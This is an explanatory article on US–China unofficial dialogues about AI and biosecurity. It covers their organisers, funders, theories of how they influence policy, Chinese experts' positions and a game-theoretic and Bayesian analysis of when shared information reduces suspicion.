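# US–China Dialogues on AI and Biosecurity: How They Are Meant to Reduce Suspicion, and Whether They Change What Governments Do

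## What are the US–China dialogues on AI and biosecurity, and who runs them?

The US–China dialogues on AI and biosecurity are unofficial meetings at which American and Chinese experts discuss how AI and biotechnology could lead to a war, a serious accident or a man-made epidemic. Biosecurity means keeping dangerous organisms, and the knowledge of how to make them, away from people who would misuse them. Think tanks and non-profit institutes organise the meetings, usually with a Chinese partner organisation, and private foundations pay for several. The talks have covered AI since around 2018, and the main series on biosecurity began in 2024. Participants cannot commit either government to anything, but they compare what the two countries are doing, look for measures both might accept, and report to officials at home.

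One of these groups met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. Before they left, two of the American participants spoke to a reporter for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who spoke anonymously. The article names nobody on the Chinese side. The non-profit INHR convenes this series with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) gives more detail on the members, who are retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and business people from 13 countries, including Russia and India.

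The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finish proposed standards for testing military AI. They also wanted to start discussing the use of AI to design chemical or biological weapons, and a working group on AI and biology began there. The testing standards took longer, and CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) sets out the 22 practices that the experts had worked on for nearly two years.

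A role-play in earlier rounds helps to explain the interest in testing. Participants imagined two countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. An algorithm failure causes one country's weapon to hit the other's aircraft and kill the pilot, though nobody ordered an attack. The players quickly recognised that nobody would believe this, and that the country at fault could not prove the death was an accident unless it had done a great deal of visible safety work beforehand.

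### Official, unofficial and in between

Diplomats sort meetings by "track". Track 1 is official diplomacy between governments, such as the Geneva talks. Track 2 covers unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who usually brief their governments afterwards. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, who attend in a personal capacity or as observers.

In practice, the line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is hard to draw. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and has funded several of these dialogues, generally avoids the term "Track 1.5" for that reason. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* explains that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission and that many have close ties to the state. Each delegation expects the other to report what it hears. Official observers sometimes sit in on meetings labelled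 Track 2, and organisers can make a series more or less official as the topic and the politics require. The American team at the Thailand meeting, for example, saw Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before it left and planned to see them again on its return.

Track 2 dialogues leave governments free to disown the result. R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT and a former official, has seven years' experience of one such dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he described it as a place to explore ideas with "total deniability" for both governments, which can take up a proposal or walk away from it. Nobody in the room can make commitments, but officials may still be listening.

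### The main series

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) have discussed AI in national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, was head of the American delegation at a public event recorded by Brookings (2025).

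Much of the work is slow discussion of what terms mean. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams spent part of their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, on six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality". They compared definitions published by agencies of their own governments rather than trying to write joint ones. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily, a state-run newspaper, that the point was to understand why the two sides define terms differently.

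The talks later held in Thailand grew out of similar work. When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the participants were developing definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, used a similar process to draft a code for military AI, consulting Chinese, American and other experts over two years. INHR now runs its series with three delegations, one American, one Chinese and one international. Founders Pledge lists the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) as co-organiser of a session on AI and biology, while INHR's account mentions only CNAS as co-host. During 2025 the biology working group met in Shanghai, online and in Geneva, where one of its meetings coincided with talks on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspection system.

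CACDA also runs the main biosecurity series with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. More than 20 experts joined the first meeting, held by video in April 2024. They started with definitions here too, then discussed oversight of risky research. A second video meeting added the screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards for AI tools used in biology (NTI, 2025). The group then met in person in Beijing in November 2025, and NTI and CACDA issued a joint statement afterwards. NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with a base in China, have since set up a separate, more technical working group, in which Chinese, American, British and EU specialists test whether AI models could help someone misuse biology.

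Four prominent computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The participants are mainly leading AI researchers from several countries, and they sign public declarations. At their fifth meeting, in London, they called on states to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

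The least is publicly known about the role of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. Founders Pledge has supported a US–China dialogue organised by the Endowment's China centre. In a separate account of its grants, Founders Pledge describes a plan for the Endowment to host Track 2 talks on extreme risks from frontier AI (the most capable models). Neither account names a Chinese partner.

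| Convener | Chinese partner or founders | Start | Main subjects | Known funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Tsinghua CISS | October 2019 | Military AI, human control of nuclear weapons, shared vocabulary | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation, Founders Pledge |
| INHR with CNAS | CACDA, for a session on AI and biology | AI and biology group: May 2024 | Testing of military AI, biological misuse of AI | Founders Pledge |
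| NTI | CACDA | April 2024 | Research oversight, DNA screening, AI in biology | None named in NTI's announcements |
| Carnegie | None named | No date published | Extreme risks from frontier AI | Founders Pledge and other donors |
| Safe AI Forum (International Dialogues on AI Safety) | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin | October 2023 | Loss of control, cyber and biological misuse | Founders Pledge recommends gifts to FAR AI, an umbrella body for the series |

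These are only some of the dialogues. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, of which only two dealt mainly with frontier AI. A commentator for China-US Focus criticised their membership, observing that most participants came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. Some related dialogues have a different mix. The China-U.S. Green Fund, for example, holds talks on the digital economy with an American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, and the Chinese delegation includes officers of chip and electronics industry bodies.

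### What each side fears

The two countries can suspect each other even if neither is planning an attack. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, explains this with the "security dilemma", a concept that the political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao writes that states pursuing their own security can unintentionally undermine the security of others. When one state feels unsafe and strengthens its defences, its rival cannot be sure that the new capability is defensive, so it builds up in turn. The first state takes that response as confirmation of its original fear, and both end up spending more and being less secure.

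The problem is worse when a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Most biological research is dual-use. A government that studies pathogens or stockpiles medicines against them may only want to protect its population, but Founders Pledge warns that a rival could easily mistake this work for a disguised weapons programme. Much AI research is dual-use too. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but also makes it more useful to whoever owns it, including an army. Satellite photographs also can't show what software does, although the data centres that run it are harder to hide.

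Each government also has more specific worries. American military leaders and lawmakers describe the Chinese army as a top security threat and accuse Beijing of targeting critical infrastructure. Xiao objects to export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances that Washington justifies on security grounds, and sees them as a policy of containment. She also fears that, in a crisis, one government will mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, as in the Green-Land problem. Either side may also worry about falling behind in the AI race, or suspect that the other's appeals for safety are a trick to slow it down.

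Edelman and Xiao both fear that terrorists or other small groups could use AI to make a biological weapon, which would threaten the United States and China regardless of which country was ahead in AI.

Even so, the two delegations do not always have the same danger in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) notes that this does not match American usage, in which "AI security" refers mainly to weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in some Track 2 exchanges, reports that Chinese policymakers and companies were more concerned with existing issues such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright in training data.

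### How a session runs

Conveners of a dialogue first look for participants whom officials in their own countries will listen to. Founders Pledge, drawing on a RAND Corporation study, stresses that the two delegations should be of similar rank. It also favours inviting the same people repeatedly, since trust takes several meetings to build.

The organisers then settle an agenda, often after speaking to officials. They have to choose topics carefully, because a discussion of AI risks can reveal how to build a dangerous system or how far a country has got in building one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has listed subjects that carry little risk of either. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) collects best practices for running the meetings, drawn from earlier dialogues and from research on Track 2 diplomacy. Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum. Brookings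 and Tsinghua CISS have usually chosen neutral countries for their meetings.

In formal sessions, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the Party's position. Scenarios, drafts and translations give people something more concrete to argue about. Shanahan recalled that where the Americans wrote "system", the Chinese text might use "platform". According to the anonymous former official, a Chinese official suggested in a discussion of acceptable error rates that a 75% safety level would be enough. He may have been joking, but the Americans were shocked.

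Delegates tend to speak more candidly after the formal session, over dinner or at the bar. Nearly every organiser and participant whom Founders Pledge interviewed insisted on the value of meeting in person for this reason. According to Founders Pledge, others can easily monitor the formal session, so delegates need to be heard giving the official line there. Private conversations are harder to overhear, and delegates can choose which parts to report.

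After the meeting, careful organisers discuss with their own delegation which claims to believe. Some groups then publish a readout, a summary of what the participants discussed or agreed. It may be a joint statement, a glossary or a list of recommendations, and it seldom binds even the participants. INHR, for example, says that its recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants.

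The last step is to tell the government, either in a formal briefing or, in the former official's words, in a "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. In 2025 Brookings and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, worked on roundtables and briefings for Trump administration officials. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* lists support for this work among its grants for that year. How information reaches the Chinese government is less visible. The former official assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind because a report through intelligence channels would reach Beijing faster.

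The main question about these dialogues is whether such a report changes what Washington or Beijing does. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, has met scepticism about Track 2 both inside government and since leaving it. Edelman's reply is that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and need outsiders to work out ideas for them. But a government can receive a good idea and still leave its weapons programmes, export rules and laboratories unchanged. Official contact has also been sparse. In September, Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held no AI dialogue since May 2024, although their leaders had agreed in May 2026 to start one.

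## How do funders and participants say these talks reduce risk?

Christian Ruhl, who led work on global catastrophic risks at the charity Founders Pledge, found most explanations of Track 2 talks too vague to be useful. Supporters spoke of "building trust" and "finding common ground", but seldom explained how a better understanding between two groups of experts would change what their governments did. In the charity's report on Track 2 diplomacy, Ruhl drew on the history of such talks and on interviews with organisers, participants and officials to describe seven theories of change, which are explanations of how a funded activity is expected to lead to the result the funder wants.

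Most of the seven depend on policy transfer, in which ideas or information from an unofficial dialogue make their way into government decisions. Ruhl therefore advises against funding dialogues that have no connection to officials.

### Sharing information and building trust

According to Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, an article for donors, the first benefit of these talks is that exchanging information lowers mutual suspicion. Delegates describe what their country is doing and suggest how the other side could check. Each delegation then briefs its own officials, and intelligence analysts compare the other side's account with evidence such as satellite images or trends in computer hardware supply. If the account holds up, the government is less uncertain about its rival and has less reason to plan for the worst.

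Ruhl cites the Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet decision-makers apparently thought this was a trick and went on to build the largest such programme in history. Ruhl relies on Soviet defectors, notably Ken Alibek, and claims only that more contact between experts could "perhaps" have prevented it.

The delegates do not have to be honest for this to work. An observer can learn something from who attends, who speaks first, and whether the other delegation listens to its own safety researchers. Delegates can also pass on news about third parties. If American biologists learned of a technique that would help terrorists but not states, they might want their Chinese counterparts to know about it.

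Ruhl treats trust separately, as something that affects both how suspicious officials are to begin with and how far new information changes their minds. Talks can reduce trust as well as increase it, and he counts a loss of trust as a benefit if the other side is dishonest. That is reasonable, but it means a dialogue can succeed in exchanging information and still leave both governments more suspicious than before.

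This process is most likely to fail when officials have to decide whether to believe what they hear. According to a Reuters report that Ruhl cites, Chinese delegates to a nuclear dialogue run by the Pacific Forum, an American institute, said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. A delegate loses nothing by saying this, and an analyst in Washington has no obvious way to check it. Ruhl accepts that nobody should take such assurances at face value.

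### Preparing the ground for official talks

Ruhl adapted the term "diplomatic subsidy" from research on lobbying. Some political scientists argue that lobbyists mostly help like-minded politicians get more done, rather than changing what they want. Similarly, Track 2 experts can do preparatory work for overstretched diplomats, such as looking for a technical solution, comparing legal interpretations or drafting the details of an agreement. Officials then take over and negotiate. The experts may also know more about the technology than the officials.

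The comparison with lobbying also suggests that this could fail when a government doesn't want an agreement, because preparatory work mainly helps governments that want one but lack the staff to prepare it. Ruhl points out that the experts may not find a solution or may propose a bad one, and that a donor may end up promoting whichever experts are loudest. He also expects early meetings to be spent mainly on exchanging information, so donors who want problems solved may have to pay for several years of talks.

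Dialogues can also train people. Western governments have too few staff who understand AI policy, and few of those staff also understand China. Someone who attends several rounds learns about both, and may later advise officials or join the government. Participants who stay in touch can also tell each other when their governments are open to a proposal. But a participant who never gets a government job, or whose contacts lose theirs after an election, may have little influence on policy.

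Many organisers hope that their dialogue will eventually turn into official (Track 1) talks. Even when official talks are under way, officials can use an unofficial meeting for what diplomats call a trial balloon. They ask a participant to mention an idea, see how the other side reacts, and then raise it formally or drop it without embarrassment. But the governments have to be willing to negotiate, which organisers cannot force.

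The China-US Focus contributor says Track 2 talks, including the Brookings series, laid "an important foundation" for the official dialogue on AI. Ruhl warns that self-promotion makes similar claims about earlier dialogues hard to judge. He found a statistical study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, which suggested that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks supported it. He considers this weak evidence, partly because organisers may choose the easier disputes.

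### Keeping in touch when governments fall out

Track 2 talks may also preserve progress through a change of government. Ruhl imagines an American president who makes progress with a rival on a dangerous technology and then loses an election. The successor isn't interested, but the unofficial dialogue continues, perhaps with some of the officials who have just lost their jobs. When the president's party returns to power four years later, the diplomats do not have to start again.

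This works only if the administration in between allows the meetings to continue and the next one still wants what they have preserved. Ruhl noticed a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and recommends including conservatives, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. Organisers also need to make clear that they do not speak for the government, because the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign states a crime.

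Personal contacts may matter most in a crisis. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker who was working at the Pentagon told Ruhl that Chinese officials had signaled alarm through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues. The message reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used an official telephone line to assure their Chinese counterparts that no attack was coming.

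This is Ruhl's most direct evidence that a message from a US–China dialogue reached people who could act on it. But the account of the unofficial part comes from one anonymous interviewee, and it still took an official call to reassure Beijing.

Ruhl suggests that something similar could happen with AI. If American intelligence agencies thought China was about to train a very powerful model, American participants could ask scientists they knew in China whether this was true and whether the training was safe. This seems less plausible than the 2020 case, in which Chinese officials wanted Washington to know about their fears. A scientist who revealed a secret project to a foreigner would be taking a serious personal risk.

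### Getting officials to pay attention

Ruhl thinks the strongest argument for Track 2 is that it can get officials to pay more attention to an issue. Scientists may notice a threat years before busy diplomats do, and realise that one country can't deal with it alone. At a dialogue they can explain the danger to eminent people from both countries, who then take it to decision-makers they know. Ruhl expects less of the message to get lost or distorted because it passes through fewer people.

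Joint statements, like those from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, may also ease the fear that one side is using safety to slow the other down. If one delegation keeps bringing long reports on AI misuse and the other has none, embarrassment may lead the second to start its own research.

This approach appeals to donors because they have few other ways to influence policy in China. They may be legally unable, or unwilling, to fund Chinese policy groups, but they can pay for a meeting that Chinese experts attend. Ruhl at first doubted that outsiders could influence a one-party state. He changed his mind after reading the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied how foreign scientists influenced Soviet arms policy. Power in Moscow was so concentrated that an idea could become policy despite strong institutional opposition once the general secretary supported it. Ruhl sees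 a similar structure in Beijing, but calls the comparison a major uncertainty.

An official who starts paying attention may still do nothing. Chinese officials may dismiss the issue as a foreign idea, or see the dialogue as an attempt to influence them. Ruhl prefers funding from neutral countries where possible, and wants delegates to ask what the other side thinks of a problem instead of telling it what to do.

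The two governments don't need to trust each other for talks to draw their attention to a risk. Officials in Beijing could become more worried about AI-designed pathogens and tighten the rules for Chinese laboratories without trusting Washington any more than before. If Ruhl is right that this is the strongest argument for the dialogues, the best case for them may have little to do with reducing suspicion.

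### How much the report claims

Ruhl describes ways Track 2 dialogues could work, but says he is not making "a definitive case for their effectiveness" and has only partly validated these theories. He also says he has not tried to rank them, because their importance probably varies by country and subject, yet he calls one of them the strongest.

Many organisers and funders cite contact theory, the idea from social psychology that members of hostile groups become less prejudiced when they meet. Ruhl leaves this argument out. He doubts that prejudice is always a major cause of disputes between states, which may have real conflicts of interest, and that a change of attitude among a few delegates would spread to a whole country.

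### What Founders Pledge has paid for

Founders Pledge has made some grants to dialogues from its own fund and arranged others for outside donors. A single session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. The table shows the main grants, including some for related nuclear talks.

| Date | Recipient or project | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pacific Forum | US–China talks on nuclear strategy | $200,000 |
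| By 2024 | Brookings | US–China AI dialogue | $100,000 |
| By 2024 | INHR and CACDA | Session on AI-related biological risk | €115,000 |
| By 2024 | Carnegie China | US–China dialogue | $100,000 |
| 2024 | US National Academy of Sciences | Forum to coordinate unofficial dialogues | $429,000 |
| From December 2024 | Carnegie Endowment | Policy work and Track 2 talks on frontier AI | $300,000, with other donors |
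| 2025 | INHR | Talks on AI and biosecurity, and on advanced AI | $200,000 |
| 2025 | Pacific Forum | New US–China–Russia dialogue | $250,000 |
| 2025 | CNAS | AI talks among the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $250,000 |
| 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Planning for US–China talks on highly advanced AI | $140,000 |
| 2025 | Brookings and Hoover | Briefings and roundtables for US officials | $50,000 |
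| 2025 | Inter Mediate | Talks between nuclear experts from several countries | $40,000 |
| October 2026 | Asilomar Dialogues | AI and nuclear risk | $100,000 |
| October 2026 | Space conflict project | US–China scenarios and a US–Russia exercise | $80,000 |

The six dialogue grants in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* total $930,000, more than half of what the fund gave away that year. About $390,000 of this went to US–China work on AI, through INHR, the Institute for Security and Technology and the Brookings–Hoover project. Some of the grants reflect Ruhl's worry about partisanship. The Institute for Security and Technology, for instance, was to plan talks that would "resonate with the current U.S. administration".

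The CNAS grant has a different rationale. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI needs, so any scheme for governing AI would need their help. The talks do not include China, and export controls are on the agenda. The talks may help the participants work together, but they can't reassure Beijing directly, and Chinese officials might see them as another technology alliance aimed at China.

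Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says that in 2025 the charity's grants "restarted critical conversations" between the United States, China and Russia. Its earlier *Reducing global risks* credits the charity with enabling the Pacific Forum's group to meet in person for the first time in five years. Policymakers had also told the charity they were frustrated that nobody had an overview of the unofficial talks, so it helped design the National Academy of Sciences forum, where organisers and officials can meet twice a year to compare what they are doing.

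Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* mentions INHR's work to educate policymakers about AI and biological risk at the 2024 REAIM summit on military AI in Seoul. Founders Pledge's examples are all meetings, briefings or new organisations. These may be necessary for policy transfer, but Founders Pledge does not connect any of them to a particular government decision.

Its spending on AI has since moved towards other work. The five grants in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) totalled more than $1 million. They paid for testing AI models, defending Britain's AI safety institutions and coordinating campaign groups, and none went to a US–China dialogue. The two October grants in the table, listed in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, support dialogue, but mainly on nuclear danger. One pays for discussions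 with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies about how a conflict in space could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

Even so, the charity considers the field short of money. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists spend a total of only $1 million to $4 million a year on back-channel diplomacy involving the United States.

### Why other funders give

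Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported work on biosecurity in China well before the NTI–CACDA talks began. In December 2017 it recommended $613,380 over three years for the Carnegie Endowment to study how people in China and India saw the security risks of biotechnology. The aim was to learn how worried policymakers were and what shaped their thinking.

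Open Philanthropy's *Chinese and Indian Perspectives on Biotech Security Risks* attributes the grant to the Endowment's respected arms control experts, including Li Bin, a former Chinese nuclear weapons scientist, and its centres in Beijing and Delhi. Open Philanthropy's main doubt was whether nuclear policy experts could do equally good work on biology, a subject in which the Endowment had little expertise.

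Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy had given NTI $6 million over three years for a biosecurity programme that included work in China. According to its *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*, Open Philanthropy was impressed by NTI's record of making progress with foreign governments on difficult security problems. It also trusted Elizabeth Cameron, a former White House official who ran the programme, but feared that NTI might not hire staff quickly enough.

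Dialogue became an explicit purpose in November 2018, when NTI received another $1.9 million. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Projects to Reduce Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* lists "reducing state biological threats" through international dialogues among the planned projects. NTI announced that Jaime Yassif, who had investigated both of the 2017 grants for Open Philanthropy, would join its staff to carry out the projects.

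These explanations are mostly about whether the right people would do the work, and contain much less than Ruhl's about how a conversation would lead to policy changes. Other funders have published even less. Open Philanthropy gave the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, $1,167,513 "to support its work on AI policy". Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the same dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, with the 2026 money meant to help leading scientists collaborate on reducing the risks of AI.

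Some older foundations have supported Track 2 talks for reasons largely unrelated to technology. Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation separate from the Endowment, has used former defense secretary William Perry's definition of Track 2 as unofficial talks that make up for "perceived shortcomings" in official ones. It funded a Track 2 visit to North Korea in 2008. In March 2026 it renewed a three-year, $600,000 grant for security dialogues in the Asia-Pacific. Their organiser, NCAFP (2026), justified them by the need for sustained contact at an uncertain time. Ford Foundation's *For a series of Track II dialogues and research projects* records $209,000 in 2021 for talks and research on "critical issues" in US–China relations.

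### What Chinese experts want from dialogue

Chinese experts also see mistrust as a central problem, but they put more weight on agreed rules and equal treatment. Three of them published their views in May 2026, around President Trump's visit to Beijing. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* cautions that these views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate in China.

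Xiao Qian, whose centre at Tsinghua runs the dialogue with Brookings, blames some of the mistrust on the idea of an "AI race". In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao explains that people who believe they are in a race put speed first and become reluctant to share information. That deepens the security dilemma, and leaders find it hard to propose cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage.

Xiao thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic in these conditions and prefers narrow, practical exchanges. For example, experts could compare methods of testing AI for safety, or rehearse what would happen if a system failed and the other country thought it was under attack. She also wants the two sides to work on shared terms and explore ways to communicate after an AI incident when nobody is sure who caused it.

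Xiao expects each small exchange to make experts more familiar with one another and gradually reduce uncertainty, until there is just enough trust to manage shared risks. This is close to Ruhl's account of information and trust, but Xiao focuses more on preparing for accidents than on learning what the other side can do. The precedents she cites, such as Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements, were arrangements between governments, so her plan would eventually need official support.

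Her colleague Sun Chenghao focuses more on where to set limits. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, starts from the two countries' agreement in November 2024 that humans should always control nuclear weapons. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that both sides should consider the benefits of using it as well as the risks. He therefore suggests that they go through nuclear systems step by step, identify the specific dangers, and agree on red lines.

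Sun also wants to extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, and suggests Track 2 participants could begin by discussing which ones. He calls Track 2 a "supplementary channel" in which scholars and retired officers build a consensus that can later support official talks. This role resembles the diplomatic subsidy.

He does not expect much openness about nuclear weapons soon, and sees more room for cooperation on non-military issues. He includes AI-related biological risks among these, along with terrorist misuse and loss of control over advanced systems. That may make biology easier to discuss, but it leaves out the suspicion that the other government has a biological weapons programme.

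Like Xiao, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sees a security dilemma in the competition over AI, and she sets firmer conditions for cooperation. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) supports exchanges on reporting accidents, testing models and detecting deepfakes, and thinks the two countries could agree on terms and compatible ways to report test results. But she insists that cooperation be reciprocal. She says China will not accept risk assessments or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US", or treat one country's test results as an international standard.

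Cai also wants clear boundaries, so that governments do not use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. She wants developing countries, not just a few technological powers, to help write the rules through the United Nations and other bodies.

Cai's conditions would make it harder to check what delegates tell each other. Ruhl's argument about information depends on each government finding evidence for the other's claims. Cai rejects "intrusive audits" of model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), training data or core engineering details. An American analyst checking a Chinese claim about an AI model would therefore have to rely on less direct evidence, such as voluntary test results or the amount of computing hardware China appears to be using.

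## How could shared information make two rival governments less suspicious?

Information from a dialogue can make a government less suspicious only if a rival with hostile plans would have been less likely to provide it. If asked about a secret weapons programme, Chinese officials would probably deny having one whether or not it existed, and American officials would do the same, so a denial from either side gives the other little reassurance.

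### Why governments can't simply ask

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational governments go to war. War harms both sides, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that each has private information about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and has reasons to misstate it.

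Fearon illustrates this with a simple model. State A can seize part of what the two states dispute, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. Before A moves, B can announce what it would fight for. If a tough announcement made A take less, B would make one even if it were bluffing. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

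Similarly, in July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, for his part, avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, because the question would have revealed how strongly Germany backed Austria and made Germany look like the aggressor.

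In Fearon's model, states want to seem more willing to fight than they are. A government trying to calm a rival is tempted instead to seem more peaceful than it is, but the rival has the same reason to discount what it hears.

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. A government may be honest about its plans today and still have good reason to break its word once it is stronger, and more information doesn't solve this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems would be the greater cause of war if one state were close to building AI far more capable than people.

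### Fear or a real conflict of aims

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways governments misjudge each other. In the spiral model, a government threatens a rival that is mainly afraid, and the threat makes the rival more hostile. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to an aggressor, which then demands more. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the choice between threats and concessions is often crucial, because one may work while the other makes matters worse.

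Reassurance can help rivals caught in a spiral of mutual fear, but it can't remove a real conflict of aims. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis doubted that the Cold War was just a misunderstanding. He thought a more conciliatory American policy might have eased tensions for a time, but that Soviet leaders would still have tried to expand their influence whenever they saw an opportunity.

The United States and China really do disagree about Taiwan, but they also misread each other over it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use Taiwan to show how this happens. In 2022 the American and Chinese defence ministers each insisted that their own country was respecting the status quo and blamed others for changing it. Most Americans thought a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, was consistent with existing policy, while China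 saw it as a major escalation.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "mistrust" for uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about how the rival saw earlier events or how much it now trusts you. Unofficial talks seem better at clearing up misunderstanding than mistrust, because a Chinese delegate has less reason to lie about how Beijing saw Pelosi's visit to Taiwan than about a secret weapon, although he might exaggerate Beijing's anger.

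Founders Pledge cites a RAND study which found that officials in both countries were often frustrated when the other side failed to understand a message they considered clear, and then took the bad reaction as a sign of hostility. Summaries of past dialogues also suggest that Chinese participants sometimes overestimate how much an American administration can control Congress, the courts or the press. An American delegate can explain these limits without asking anyone to trust Washington's intentions.

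### How much to believe a denial or a site visit

Bayes' rule is a formula for working out how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance (0.40) that its rival has a hidden hostile programme. At a dialogue, the rival's delegates deny it. Perhaps 95% of innocent rivals would issue a denial, and 85% of guilty ones. The new probability of guilt is the share of all denials that come from guilty rivals:

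(0.40 × 0.85) ÷ (0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 0.37

A rival's denial does little to reduce suspicion, because a guilty rival would be almost as likely to make it as an innocent one. If a government instead asks to visit a laboratory it suspects, an innocent rival might still refuse, to protect commercial secrets or unrelated military work, but a guilty one has much more to lose by agreeing.

| Response | Innocent rivals who would give it | Guilty rivals who would give it | Belief in a hostile programme (0.40 before) |
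|---|---|---|---|
| Denies having a programme | 95% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Grants a visit | 60% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Refuses a visit | 40% | 90% | 0.60 |

Before it asks, the government should expect a 40% chance of permission, which would lower its suspicion to 0.10, and a 60% chance of refusal, which would raise it to 0.60. Its average suspicion afterwards will be 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.40, the same as before it asked. This is true of any evidence, so a government that reasons correctly can expect a dialogue to make it better informed, but can't expect in advance to become less suspicious.

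Asking for a visit lowers suspicion to 0.30 on average if the rival is innocent, but raises it to 0.55 if the rival is guilty. The claim that exchanging information lowers suspicion therefore depends on the rival being less dangerous than the government already thinks. That may well be true of the United States and China, but supporters of dialogue have to argue for it separately.

A change in belief also has to be large enough to change a decision. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, two states choose at the same time whether to arm or hold back, and some states are hostile and always arm. For example, a peaceful state might get 1 point if both hold back, 0 if both arm, 0.5 if it arms alone and −1 if only its rival arms. With these payoffs, even a peaceful state that expects a peaceful rival to hold back will hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is hostile is below one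 in three.

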